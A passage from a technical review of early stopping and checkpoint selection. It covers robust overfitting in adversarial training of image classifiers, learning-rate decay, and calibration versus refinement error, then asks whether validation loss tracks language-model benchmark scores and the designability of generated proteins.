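| SVHN (house numbers) | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

On the first three datasets, error on unaltered images fell slightly while robust error rose sharply. A stopping rule that monitored ordinary accuracy would have let training continue and returned a less robust network. The ImageNet figures come from further training of a publicly released model and fluctuated widely from epoch to epoch, so the size of the ImageNet rise is less certain than the others.

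Rice and colleagues then tried four smoother schedules on CIFAR-10, including a cosine decay and a linear one. Robust overfitting still occurred, and none of them matched the best checkpoint of the abrupt schedule. In a separate experiment with an attack that needed less computation, a schedule that rose and then fell over 50 epochs ended with an error close to its lowest. Too few epochs left the network undertrained and too many brought the overfitting back, so choosing the number of epochs served the same purpose as early stopping.

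With early stopping, ordinary adversarial training also matched most of the field's apparent progress. TRADES, a leading method, had a reported robust error of 43.4%. With the same architecture and attack, Rice and colleagues got 42.3% from ordinary adversarial training by keeping the best checkpoint. TRADES itself depended on early stopping, and its error rose from 44.1% to 50.6% when they let it train to the end. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* that the published TRADES code cuts the learning rate at epoch 75 and ends training one epoch later.

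Rice and colleagues picked these best checkpoints by their test error, which makes the results look better than they should. On a smaller network, they measured this bias by choosing a checkpoint with 1,000 held-out training images. Its test error was 46.9%, against 46.7% for the checkpoint with the lowest test error, so choosing without the test set kept nearly all of the benefit. Without early stopping, penalties on large weights left the final error above 50%, and two kinds of data augmentation left it at about 49%. Only adding 500,000 extra images with machine-generated labels clearly improved on early stopping, and that method also needed a well-chosen checkpoint. In adversarial training on a small dataset, stopping near the validation minimum beat the usual alternatives, provided that the validation measure was robust error.

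### What decay changes

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, tested whether lowering the learning rate causes robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, the overfitting did not appear by the end of training if they never lowered the rate. When they lowered it, the overfitting began immediately, whichever epoch they chose. Larger cuts, up to a factor of 20, made it worse.

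One explanation is that adversarial training is a contest between the attack and the weight updates. At a high learning rate, the network cannot memorise the altered training images, so the attack keeps succeeding on many of them. In one experiment, altered images that the network got wrong at epoch 60 were tested again after epoch 150. The later network got fewer than 25% of them right without learning-rate decay and most of them right with it, but what it had memorised with decay made new images easier to attack.

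Robust overfitting can begin before any cut in the learning rate, however, as Rice and colleagues saw on SVHN. They started that run at a rate of 0.01, which the CIFAR-10 runs reached only after a cut, so the overfitting may depend on the rate being low rather than on when it is lowered.

The quadratic model suggests why a low learning rate would allow memorising. If ηh is above 2, each update moves the weight further from the minimum. Plain gradient descent at a rate of 0.1 therefore can't settle in any direction with a curvature above 20, whereas at 0.01 the limit is 200. Belloni and colleagues found that the largest curvature tended to rise during decay in both of their networks. Settling in these high-curvature directions may add useful detail when a language model sees each text once, but mostly memorised detail when a classifier sees the same 50,000 images 200 times. That would explain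 both effects of decay, although none of these experiments tested the explanation in both settings.

More data helps, as expected if memorising is the problem. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 together with images from a diffusion model that had learned only from the CIFAR-10 training images. Each run had 400 epochs of the same length, and the learning rate followed a cosine decay.

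| Generated images | Best epoch | Robust accuracy at best epoch | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.8% | 62.8% |

With half a million generated images, the gap between the best and last checkpoints disappeared even though the learning rate still decayed, so early stopping made almost no difference. With 20 million generated images and larger batches, training for 2,000 epochs instead of 400 raised the final accuracy from 63.8% to 67.2%. Decay therefore leads to robust overfitting only when the network has few enough examples to memorise.

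Changes to the training method can also close the gap between the best checkpoint and the final one. Wang, Li and colleagues combined a smaller cut in the learning rate with an extra loss term that keeps the network's predictions close to those made using an average of its earlier weights. On a standard 18-layer network, robust accuracy was 51.1% at the best checkpoint and 51.2% at the end. With ordinary adversarial training, it fell from 47.5% to 42.3% under the same attack.

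More recent papers describe the phenomenon in more detail but do not settle its cause. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that it is much milder when the attack can change each colour value by only 2 instead of 8. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compared the best and last checkpoints and found test images that the last one still classified correctly when unaltered but no longer classified correctly under attack. It too attributes this to the network memorising noise in the training images.

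Adjusting the schedule may not be enough for other kinds of model. *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) studied models that link images with text, in which adversarial training adjusts only a short learned prompt. Their robust loss was higher on new classes than on the training classes at every learning rate tested, from 0.001 to 0.004, and at every training length tested, from 50 to 200 epochs.

### Do networks get stuck in local minima?

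An older explanation for a plateau is that the weights have reached a local minimum of the training loss. Gradient descent can escape if even one direction leads downhill, so getting stuck in a local minimum seems unlikely in large networks, though still possible.

Belloni and colleagues provide some direct evidence. They took checkpoints x from throughout training, compared each with the final weights x*, and computed

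τ = −∇L(x) · (x* − x) / (L(x) − L(x*))

A positive τ means that the downhill direction at x points at least partly towards the final weights. At a local minimum the slope is zero, so τ would be zero too. In both the language model and the image classifier, τ was positive at nearly every checkpoint. The loss also fell all the way along the straight line from the weights at the start of the decay to those at the end, so there was no ridge between them.

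The training runs therefore didn't have to escape a local minimum on the way to their final weights. The test cannot show whether better weights existed elsewhere, because it uses the end of each run as its reference point. It also covers only two fairly small networks.

Some training runs that look trapped in a local minimum have stopped without reaching one. For example, some physics-informed networks failed with 32-bit arithmetic but succeeded with 64-bit. One 64-bit network still failed in He and Yuan's comparison, possibly because it was trapped in a local minimum.

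Learning-rate decay removes the protection that small batches give against shallow minima. Suppose a dip in the training loss has a rim only 0.02 above its bottom. With the numbers used earlier, a learning rate of 0.1 keeps the loss an average of 0.105 above a minimum, so the weights would soon escape the dip. At a rate of 0.01 the average is 0.010, and they could stay there for a long time. Lowering the rate too early can therefore leave the weights stuck in a dip they would otherwise have escaped, which is a further reason to keep the rate high at first.

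### Telling plateaus apart by branching

A flat loss curve looks much the same whether the cause is noise, a nearly flat region or a true minimum. A practitioner can distinguish them by branching the run:

1. Save a checkpoint on the plateau, including the optimiser's internal state.
2. Continue one copy at the same learning rate.
3. In a second copy, lower the rate to a tenth or less and train until the loss settles.
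4. After the first copy has trained for a while longer, branch again from it and apply exactly the same decay.
5. Compare the final losses of the two decayed branches.

The noise-floor formula and the valley example predict these results for the training loss:

| Cause of the plateau | Loss just after the rate falls | Final loss of the later branch |
|---|---|---|
| Noise around a minimum | Drops quickly, then levels off | Same as the earlier branch |
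| Noise hiding progress along a valley | Drops quickly | Lower |
| Nearly flat region, little noise | Hardly changes | Slightly lower |
| True minimum, little noise | Hardly changes | Same |

In the two-weight example, the branch from step 500 has a loss of 0.960 after 200 steps of decay, and the branch from step 1,000 has a loss of 0.910. The later branch has the lower loss, so training at the high rate was still making worthwhile progress even though the loss had plateaued.

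A very flat region and a true minimum are the hardest pair to tell apart, because the difference between the branches may be too small to see. Computing the slope over the whole training set helps, since a slope clearly different from zero rules out a minimum. Raising the learning rate should also speed up progress across a flat region, as long as the steeper directions stay stable. If the test points to a minimum, it can't show whether a lower one exists. Finding out requires training again from different starting weights.

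If the training and validation losses both fall after a learning-rate cut, the cut has restarted progress in a stalled run. If the training loss falls while the validation measure gets worse, the cut has triggered overfitting, and the best checkpoint is probably close to the cut.

At high learning rates, the loss sometimes spikes temporarily. Wen and colleagues found that starting the decay just after a spike typically raised the final validation loss by 0.01 or more, so they recommend waiting until the loss has settled or going back to a checkpoint from before the spike.

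### Setting patience and comparing checkpoints

A patience rule should not be able to end training before the schedule has lowered the learning rate. If the schedule cuts the rate at epochs 100 and 150, a patience of 10 epochs could easily stop a run on the first plateau. The simplest solution is to switch off the stopping rule until after the first cut and reset its counter at each later one. Some training programs lower the rate automatically when the validation loss stalls. In that case, the patience for stopping has to be longer than the patience for the cut.

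The practitioner should still save the best checkpoint throughout training, because it may come before the last learning-rate cut. In adversarial training the best period can be very short, so robust error is worth measuring after every epoch around a cut.

A cosine schedule lowers the learning rate gradually, so there is no single cut after which to stop. Halfway through a cosine decay from 0.1 to zero, the rate is still 0.05, and the noise floor in the earlier example is 0.051, five times its value at a rate of 0.01. Stopping then leaves much of the noise in the network's weights. If training has to stop at that point for lack of time, a short final decay would probably improve the result.

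Checkpoints are comparable only after equal learning-rate decay. In the two-weight example, the run that decayed from step 500 has a loss of 0.960 at step 700, while the run still at a learning rate of 0.1 has a loss of 1.005 at step 1,000. The second checkpoint looks worse but is the better one to continue from, because decaying its learning rate lowers the loss to 0.910. The decays must match in shape as well as length. Dremov and colleagues started from a single checkpoint and found that the shape alone changed the final validation loss, and that the optimiser's other settings during the decay could matter just as much.

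Giving each stopping point an equal decay takes extra computation, but much less than separate runs. Comparing models trained for 12,500, 25,000 and 50,000 steps would take 87,500 steps in total with three cosine runs. Wen and colleagues calculate a total of 53,750 with one constant-rate run and a decay branching off for the last 10% of each length. Kim and colleagues tuned training length with a separate run for each number of epochs. This could probably be done with less computation in the same way, as long as the validation measure is still improving when each decay ends. If the measure reaches its best partway through a decay, as in robust overfitting, the fair comparison is between the best points of the branches rather than their ends.

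## Whether a rising validation loss means a worse classifier or language model

Validation loss can rise without the network making more mistakes, even when checkpoints are compared fairly, after equal learning-rate decay. Suppose a two-class classifier gets nine of ten validation items right and gives its predicted class a probability of 0.90 every time. Each correct item has a cross-entropy loss of 0.105 and the wrong one has 2.303, so the mean is 0.325. After more training, the network makes the same ten predictions with a probability of 0.99. The loss on each correct item falls to 0.010, but the loss on the wrong one doubles to 4.605. The mean rises 44% to 0.470, while accuracy stays at 90%.

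This increase in loss is easy to reverse. Because the network is right only 90% of the time, replacing every 0.99 with 0.90 returns the loss to 0.325. A patience rule would have counted the later checkpoint as worse, although the two checkpoints are equally good after the correction.

Erkek, Balci and Halay (2026) recorded a real run much like this in *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset*. They trained a network with six convolutional layers for ten epochs, numbered from 0, and held out 5,000 images for validation.

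| Epoch | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.663 | 0.772 | 73.67% |
| 5 | 0.532 | 0.814 | 73.40% |
| 6 | 0.405 | 0.773 | 74.77% |
| 7 | 0.299 | 0.866 | 74.45% |
| 8 | 0.225 | 0.949 | 74.31% |
| 9 | 0.160 | 1.126 | 73.60% |

Between epochs 4 and 9 the validation loss rose by 46%, but the number of correctly classified images changed by only three or four. Erkek and colleagues still favour stopping near the loss minimum, because the later checkpoints assign too much confidence to wrong answers. Accuracy also fell by about one percentage point after epoch 6, but a single run is weak evidence of a real decline. Their log does not include the loss after rescaling, which would show how much of the rise came from overconfidence.

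### Calibration error and refinement error

The ten-item example is a special case of a general result about proper losses. A loss is proper if, on average, no prediction does better than the true probabilities. Cross-entropy is proper, and so is the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the right answer.

The expected value of any proper loss is the sum of two errors. Let f(X) be the probabilities that a network predicts for an input X, and let C be how often each class really occurs among all the inputs that get the same prediction. For cross-entropy,

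expected loss = E[Σᵢ Cᵢ ln(Cᵢ/fᵢ(X))] + E[−Σᵢ Cᵢ ln Cᵢ]

where the sums run over the classes. The first term is the calibration error. It is zero only if the predicted probabilities match the real frequencies. The second is the refinement error, the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the network's prediction and also knows how often such predictions are right. If the ten items are typical, the refinement error in the example is 0.325 at both checkpoints, and the calibration error rises from zero to about 0.14.

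Refinement error measures how well a network tells the classes apart, and it is more sensitive than accuracy. Suppose another network also classifies 90% of items correctly, but gets 100% right in one half of the data and 80% in the other, and gives different probabilities in the two halves. Its refinement error is 0 in the first half and 0.50 in the second, or 0.25 on average. It makes as many mistakes as the network in the example, but a user can tell from its probabilities where to expect them.

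Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, proved that refinement error is also the lowest loss anyone can reach by relabelling the network's outputs:

refinement error = min over g of the expected loss of g(f(X))

Here g can be any function that turns one set of predicted probabilities into another. Calibration error is the amount by which the best g lowers the loss. This suggests a way to estimate both errors, but a practitioner cannot search through every possible g, because with a few thousand validation examples, some function would always fit their accidental features.

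Temperature scaling avoids this by limiting g to a family with one adjustable number, β. It raises each predicted probability to the power β, then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. Predictions become less confident when β is below 1 and more confident when it is above 1. In the ten-item example, the best β is 0.478, which turns 0.99 back into 0.90. The most probable class stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

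To estimate the two errors, a practitioner finds the β that gives the lowest validation loss. The remaining loss estimates the refinement error, and the reduction in loss estimates the calibration error. The split is approximate. For example, if a network is overconfident about dogs and underconfident about cats, no single β corrects both, and the remaining calibration error is counted as refinement error.

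### Why the two errors reach their minima at different epochs

Like the linear classifier that Wu and colleagues analysed, a network that already fits nearly all its training labels can still lower the training loss by becoming more confident. It makes more mistakes on new examples than on training examples, so its confidence on the new ones is too high and the calibration error rises. Meanwhile, the network may still be getting better at telling the classes apart. Berta and colleagues consider this pattern typical of deep learning.

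Validation loss is the sum of calibration error and refinement error, so its minimum normally falls between theirs. Suppose calibration error is lowest at epoch 20, refinement error at epoch 60 and their sum at epoch 35. The checkpoint from epoch 35 is more overconfident than the one from epoch 20 and worse at separating the classes than the one from epoch 60. Rescaling can correct the overconfidence afterwards, but not the weaker class separation, which would have improved with another 25 epochs of training.

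Berta and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration error and refinement error reached their minima at different points in training, neither of which was where the loss was lowest. They trained without weight decay to make the effect easier to see, so it may be smaller in ordinary runs. They also noticed that the learning-rate schedule and the strength of regularisation affect how calibration error changes during training.

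### Stopping on refinement error

Their remedy is to leave calibration error out of the choice of checkpoint:

1. After each epoch, find the best β on the validation set and record the validation loss after rescaling.
2. Keep the checkpoint for which this rescaled loss is lowest.
3. Use that checkpoint's β to rescale its outputs from then on.

Finding β takes little time, because cross-entropy is a convex function of β and 30 successive halvings of an interval are enough. Ranjan and colleagues had already reported in 2024 that choosing the epoch by a rescaled loss improved image classifiers and fine-tuned language models, and the split into two errors explains why.

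Berta and colleagues tested the rule with two residual networks, ResNet-18 and the wider WideResNet, on three image datasets. They trained for 300 epochs in each run and held out 10% of the training images. They rescaled the outputs of every chosen network, so the differences in the table come only from the choice of epoch. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Dataset and network | Test loss, epoch chosen by raw loss | Test loss, epoch chosen by rescaled loss | Accuracy, raw | Accuracy, rescaled |
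|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.123 | 0.120 | 95.9% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 1.015 | 0.983 | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.798 | 0.771 | 78.4% | 78.5% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 0.120 | 0.119 | 96.9% | 97.0% |
| SVHN, WideResNet | 0.109 | 0.109 | 97.3% | 97.3% |

On CIFAR-100, the test loss fell by about 3%, but accuracy hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 made almost 10% fewer mistakes. On SVHN, the choice made almost no difference. Stopping at the minimum of the raw loss gave slightly worse results in most of these settings.

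The rule needs a reasonably large validation set. Berta and colleagues also tested it on 196 tabular datasets, in which each example is a row of numbers and categories, with two kinds of neural network and a method that combines decision trees. They used the rescaled loss to choose the models' settings as well as the epoch. This lowered the test loss on most of the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 rows. Results on smaller datasets were noisy, and the advantage became clear only at about 10,000 rows, or 1,600 validation examples. With fewer validation examples, the rule is more likely to pick an epoch whose rescaled loss is low by chance.

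### Length and direction in logistic regression

The two minima need not coincide, as a simple model shows. Berta and colleagues analysed a linear classifier for two classes, each with a bell-shaped distribution of inputs around its own centre. The classifier gives one class the probability 1/(1 + exp(−w·x)), where x is the input and w is the weight vector.

The direction of w determines how well the classifier separates the classes, and so fixes the refinement error. The length of w determines how confident the predictions are. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the inputs within each class and w* the best possible weights. Then define

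- confidence: ‖w‖ = √(wᵀΣw)
- expertise: a = wᵀΣw*/‖w‖

Making w longer raises the confidence, ‖w‖, but doesn't change the expertise, a. The calibration error is zero when the two are equal. Multiplying w by a/‖w‖ makes them equal without changing the refinement error, and temperature scaling does exactly that for this classifier.

Training has to find both a good direction and a suitable length for the weight vector, and may not reach them at the same time. Berta and colleagues calculated the calibration and refinement errors for logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, in the limit of many inputs and many examples. Weakening the penalty stands in for training longer. In one example, with half as many inputs as examples, choosing the penalty by refinement error rather than by the loss lowered the final loss by 2%. The largest reduction across the problems they examined was 25%.

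Which error reaches its minimum first depends on the data. If most inputs are about equally informative, calibration error usually bottoms out first, as it does in image classification. If only a few of many inputs are informative, as may be the case with genetic data, refinement error reaches its minimum first. The better stopping point is then before the loss minimum, so separating the two errors does not always favour longer training.

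A rising validation loss is harmless for a classifier if the loss after rescaling is still falling and the user is willing to rescale. Someone who needs only the predicted class can ignore calibration error. But for a hospital that acts on the raw probabilities, the later network in the ten-item example is worse. Temperature scaling never changes which class the network predicts, so it cannot help when accuracy falls, as in robust overfitting or Yuan and colleagues' experiments with wrong labels.

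### Benchmark scores after the loss turns up

A language model that overfits on repeated text is not necessarily becoming less useful either. Its validation loss is an average over all held-out tokens, but developers mostly care about tasks such as answering questions. They measure performance on these tasks with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems.

In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary language model with 1 billion weights for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens. Its benchmark scores kept improving after its validation loss started to rise.

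A language model's validation loss can rise without lowering its score on a multiple-choice benchmark. The tester computes the model's loss on the text of each option and counts the option with the lowest loss as the model's answer, so only the order of the losses matters. Suppose that between two checkpoints the loss on the correct option rises from 2.0 to 2.5, and the loss on the closest wrong option rises from 2.2 to 3.1. The model has become worse at predicting both texts, but it still picks the correct option, and its margin has grown from 0.2 to 0.6.

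After the model began to overfit, its measured average loss rose on both correct and wrong options, but the gap between the two kept widening. The gap can also widen because the model becomes surer of questions it already gets right, so it does not prove that more answers are correct, and the rising benchmark scores are better evidence of that.

Ni and colleagues suggest that repetition makes a model too confident about certain passages, which greatly increases its loss wherever it is wrong. This would be the same problem as in the ten-item example, but they did not rescale the outputs to check. They expect overconfidence to do little harm in generated text too, as long as it affects unimportant tokens. As evidence, they cite a model with 1.7 billion weights, trained for about 150 epochs on 10 billion tokens, mostly Python code. Its validation loss began rising early, but its scores on programming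 benchmarks held up for longer.

Overfitting did eventually lower benchmark scores in their experiments. With only 500 million tokens and 192 epochs, performance declined late in training. Among ordinary models trained on 1 billion tokens for 96 epochs, scores got consistently worse as model size increased from 1 billion to 8 billion weights.

Ni and colleagues also trained models on text of low, medium and high quality. Benchmark scores improved substantially with quality, but the medium-quality text gave the lowest validation loss. They again attribute the mismatch to overconfidence. Another possible explanation is that the medium-quality text most closely resembled the validation text, which came from a different collection than the training text.

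### When benchmark scores also decline

Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, trained a model with about 600 million weights on 3 billion tokens for 120 epochs. The validation loss began to rise at about step 10,000 (epoch 28), but scores on two benchmarks did not begin to fall until about step 30,000 (epoch 84). The benchmarks were HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short description, and PIQA, a test of physical common sense.

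The results of Ni and colleagues and of Gao and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. Ni and colleagues compared the options in a run of 64 epochs, which may have ended before any decline in benchmark scores. The epoch numbers are not strictly comparable because the models and datasets differ, but scores could have fallen later in a longer run. Ni and colleagues also lowered the learning rate over the last tenth of training, which may have improved the final scores, whereas Gao and colleagues kept it constant after a short warmup. In both studies, the validation loss reached its minimum well before benchmark scores began to fall.

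Regularisation was a better way to improve the scores than training past the minimum. Gao and colleagues found that the plain model, with the usual weight decay of 0.1, averaged 46.8% on six benchmarks. A weight decay of 0.5 raised the average to 50.0%, and 10% dropout in the model's feed-forward layers raised it to 51.3%. Dropout also gave a much lower validation loss.

By contrast, 10% dropout in the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, stopped the validation loss from rising but did not significantly improve benchmark scores. A rise in validation loss is not necessarily a sign of a worse model, and preventing it may not make the model better.

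### Runs that fall on one curve

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) conclude in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* that validation loss predicts a language model's benchmark performance however the model was trained. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million weights on limited text, sometimes repeating it and sometimes adding paraphrases written by another language model. When they plotted each model's mean accuracy on five benchmarks against its validation loss, models of every size, with either kind of extra text, fell on a single curve.

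Qin and colleagues found a single curve for tests of mathematics, trivia and programming as well. Small models get hardly any of these questions right, so the researchers measured the loss on the correct answers instead of accuracy. This makes the result less surprising, because one loss is being used to predict another.

The runs on these curves do not really test what Ni and colleagues observed. Qin and colleagues chose the learning rate and weight decay that gave the lowest validation loss, and with heavily repeated text the best weight decay was as high as 1.6. They also lowered the learning rate during each run. Each point is therefore the end of a separately tuned run, whereas the disputed cases are checkpoints taken long after an overfitting run reached its minimum validation loss. The curves also cover a fortyfold range of model sizes, so small departures from them would be hard to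 see.

Chen and colleagues tested their models trained on altered text on five benchmarks. The results have the same limitation, because they used each model's checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. All seven altered versions had lower losses and higher average scores than the plain model, but the one with the lowest loss did not have the highest average score. Its loss was 3.79 after a final learning-rate decay, and it averaged 42.9%, while a model with a loss of 3.87 averaged 43.3%. That difference is small compared with the noise in the scores. On single benchmarks the two models differed by up to 2.4 points, and neither was always ahead.

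These results support using validation loss to compare models that are each at or near their own minimum. They provide much less evidence about whether a model gets worse as soon as it passes that minimum.

### Pre-training loss and results after fine-tuning

Developers usually pre-train a language model on general text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of the tasks they want it to do. A low pre-training loss is useful only if it leads to good results after fine-tuning.

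Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, tested whether the weight decay that gives the lowest pre-training loss also gives the best model after fine-tuning. They pre-trained models of the Llama-2 and OLMo-2 designs with different weight decays and fine-tuned each on six sets of reasoning problems.

| Model | Training tokens per weight | Weight decay with lowest pre-training loss | Weight decay with best results after fine-tuning |
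|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion weights | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five groups, the weight decay that gave the best results after fine-tuning was higher than the one that minimised the pre-training loss. In the last group, the clearest case, weight decays of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 gave validation losses of 2.609, 2.621 and 2.706, but the models with the two higher losses did noticeably better after fine-tuning, so choosing by loss would have selected the worst of the three. Higher weight decay still had an advantage when Han and colleagues changed the learning rate in pre-training, and the learning rate, weight decay and batch size in fine-tuning.

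Weight decay may make a model's internal representations easier to adapt. In models trained with more weight decay, a linear classifier could usually predict a text's topic or sentiment more accurately from their internal activations. These models also had a smaller gap between training and validation loss. These correlations do not establish which property helps with fine-tuning.

Each group contained at most ten models, and models with a lower pre-training loss still tended to get better results. Han and colleagues add that for very large models, or models trained on far more text for their size, a much lower loss may outweigh the benefit of being easier to adapt. Their experiment compares finished runs with different settings, so it is more relevant to choosing a weight decay than to deciding when to stop.

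### What would settle the disagreement

None of these studies measured the same checkpoints in all the ways that matter. One experiment could do so:

1. Train a language model repeatedly on a limited text with ordinary weight decay. Continue until well after its benchmark scores start to fall, and save checkpoints throughout.
2. Give every checkpoint the same short learning-rate decay.
3. Measure the validation loss before and after temperature scaling, using separate text to find β.
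4. Score each checkpoint on multiple-choice questions and on answers it generates itself, both before and after fine-tuning.
5. Plot the scores against the losses, together with those of well-regularised models trained on the same text.

If the late checkpoints fall on the same curve as the regularised models, Qin and colleagues are right that the loss is a sufficient guide. If the checkpoints score better than the curve predicts from their losses, overfitting does less harm than the loss suggests, as Ni and colleagues believe.

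Measuring the rescaled loss would test their explanation. If overconfidence is the cause, the rescaled loss should keep falling after the raw loss starts to rise, and reach its minimum at about the time the benchmark scores peak. In a run like that of Gao and colleagues, this would be near step 30,000 instead of step 10,000. If the rescaled loss rises with the raw loss while the scores are still improving, general overconfidence cannot be the cause. The cause might then be overconfidence limited to certain passages, which a single β cannot correct, or a real decline in skill at predicting text that the benchmarks do not test. The scores on generated answers would help distinguish these, since a model that has become worse at predicting text in general should also write worse answers.

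## Whether loss tracks the quality of generated protein designs

A protein-design model has to propose proteins that nobody has made, so there are no right answers to compare its designs with. Researchers therefore judge these models by running other networks on the designs, and some also use the results to choose a checkpoint.

### How designability works

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Every amino acid adds the same few atoms to the chain's backbone. Backbones contain recurring local shapes, mainly helices (coils) and strands, which lie side by side to form sheets.

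Many design models generate only a backbone, as a list of coordinates. A second network, usually ProteinMPNN, then proposes an amino acid sequence that should fold into that backbone, a task called inverse folding. Laboratories make proteins from sequences, so a backbone is useless unless some sequence folds into it.

Designability is the share of generated backbones for which such a sequence seems to exist. *Generating Highly Designable Proteins with Geometric Algebra Flow Matching* (2024) describes the usual way to measure it:

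1. Generate a backbone.
2. Use ProteinMPNN to design eight sequences for it.
3. Predict how each sequence folds with ESMFold, a network that predicts a protein's structure from its sequence.
4. Lay each predicted structure over the generated backbone as closely as possible, and compute the root-mean-square distance between corresponding atoms.
5. Accept the backbone if the smallest of the eight distances is below 2 ångströms (Å).

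With xᵢ for the position of atom i in the backbone, yᵢ for its position in the prediction and n for the number of atoms, the distance in step 4 is

√((1/n) · Σᵢ |xᵢ − yᵢ|²)

Suppose the eight distances are 1.7, 2.4, 2.9, 3.1, 3.3, 4.0, 5.2 and 6.8 Å. The backbone passes, although seven of its eight sequences fail.

*Zatom-2* (Cretu, Abrudan and colleagues, 2026) reports both the share of backbones that pass and the share of sequences that pass. For one model, 88% of backbones passed but only 61% of sequences did. If every sequence had an independent 61% chance of passing, over 99.9% of backbones would have had at least one passing sequence. The failures must therefore be concentrated in certain backbones, so the score depends on the backbone and not just on luck with the sequences.

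Scores from different papers are often not comparable. Cretu and colleagues use a stricter limit of 1.5 Å and newer networks for steps 2 and 3. Protein length also matters. FrameDiff, an older model, had a designability of 81% on proteins of 60 to 128 amino acids, but 28% on a test with lengths from 100 to 500.

### What DISCO's loss leaves out

DISCO is a model that generates a protein's sequence and structure together, if required around another molecule that the protein should bind. Rector-Brooks, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *General Multimodal Protein Design Enables DNA-Encoding of Chemistry*, trained it on known structures from the Protein Data Bank with the objective

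L = 1 · L_sequence + 4 · L_coordinates + 4 · L_local + 0.03 · L_map

- The sequence loss is the cross-entropy of the model's predictions for amino acids that the training procedure has hidden.
- The coordinate loss is the squared error in the atoms' positions after the model has tried to remove added noise. Atoms of a small molecule bound to the protein count 11 times as much as the protein's own.
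- The local-distance loss measures how far the distances between nearby atoms are from their true values.
- The distance-map loss concerns a coarser prediction of the distances between pairs of amino acids.

Plotting the four loss terms separately, which helps with other weighted sums, would not be enough to judge the quality of the designs, because none of the terms involves generating a whole protein or checking that its sequence folds.

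In training, the model learns to restore a known protein from a copy with some noise added and part of the sequence hidden. To generate a new protein, it starts from pure noise and an entirely hidden sequence and takes 200 steps, each working on the result of the one before, so an early mistake can spoil every later step.

The generation procedure can greatly affect the quality of a model's designs without changing its loss. Rector-Brooks and colleagues measured co-designability, which is like designability except that the model's own sequence has to fold into the model's own structure, without help from ProteinMPNN. With a single checkpoint, co-designability ranged from 16% to 88% depending on the generation settings, while the weights, and therefore the loss, stayed the same. The standard procedure never changes an amino acid once the model has chosen it. A better one hides random positions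 again at each step, so that the model can correct its mistakes.

### When the training data are not designable

A generative model's loss is lowest when its outputs follow the same distribution as the training data. Matching that distribution is the wrong goal if many of the training proteins would fail the designability test. If 70% of the training proteins pass, a model that fits the data perfectly should score about 70%. A model that scores 95% must be generating designable proteins more often than they occur in the data.

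*Hierarchical Protein Backbone Generation with Latent and Structure Diffusion* (Yim, Jaakik and colleagues, 2025) reports that an existing model, FrameFlow, had a designability of 91% when trained on experimental structures and 23% when trained on the AlphaFold Database, a large collection of predicted structures.

They trained their own model on the database and steered its generation in two ways. One pushed it towards a low predicted alignment error, which is the structure predictor AlphaFold2's estimate of the error in its own prediction. The other pushed it towards more contacts between amino acids that are far apart in the chain. The last column of the table shows how much the mix of helices and strands in the generated proteins differed from the mix in the training data, where zero is a perfect match.

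| Steering | Designability | Distance from training data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 0.86 |
| Lower predicted error | 94% | 1.03 |
| More long-range contacts | 33% | 0.24 |
| Both | 74% | 0.26 |

Each kind of steering alone improved one measure and worsened the other, but the two together improved both, so the goals don't always conflict. The experiment shows that a close fit to the data doesn't guarantee high designability. It doesn't show how designability changes as the loss falls, because steering changes how the model generates proteins, not its weights.

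The same problem affects inverse folding. ProteinMPNN learns by predicting the amino acids of natural proteins from their backbones, and researchers have traditionally scored such models by sequence recovery, the percentage of natural amino acids they get right. But two sequences that are only 30% similar can fold into the same structure, so a prediction that counts as wrong may still be good for design.

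In *Fast non-autoregressive inverse folding with discrete diffusion*, Yang, Barzilay and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned ProteinMPNN to choose many amino acids at once, which made it 23 times faster. Recovery fell from 47.9% to 39.9%, but the average distance between the intended structure and the predicted fold rose only from 2.01 to 2.11 Å. Judging the new version by recovery would have made it look much worse than it was.

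A large drop in recovery can still be a warning of worse designs. When the same fine-tuned network chose amino acids in a cruder order, recovery fell to 33.6% and the distance rose to 2.86 Å. However, a small difference in recovery between two good models is weak evidence of which is better for design.

### Choosing a checkpoint by its designs

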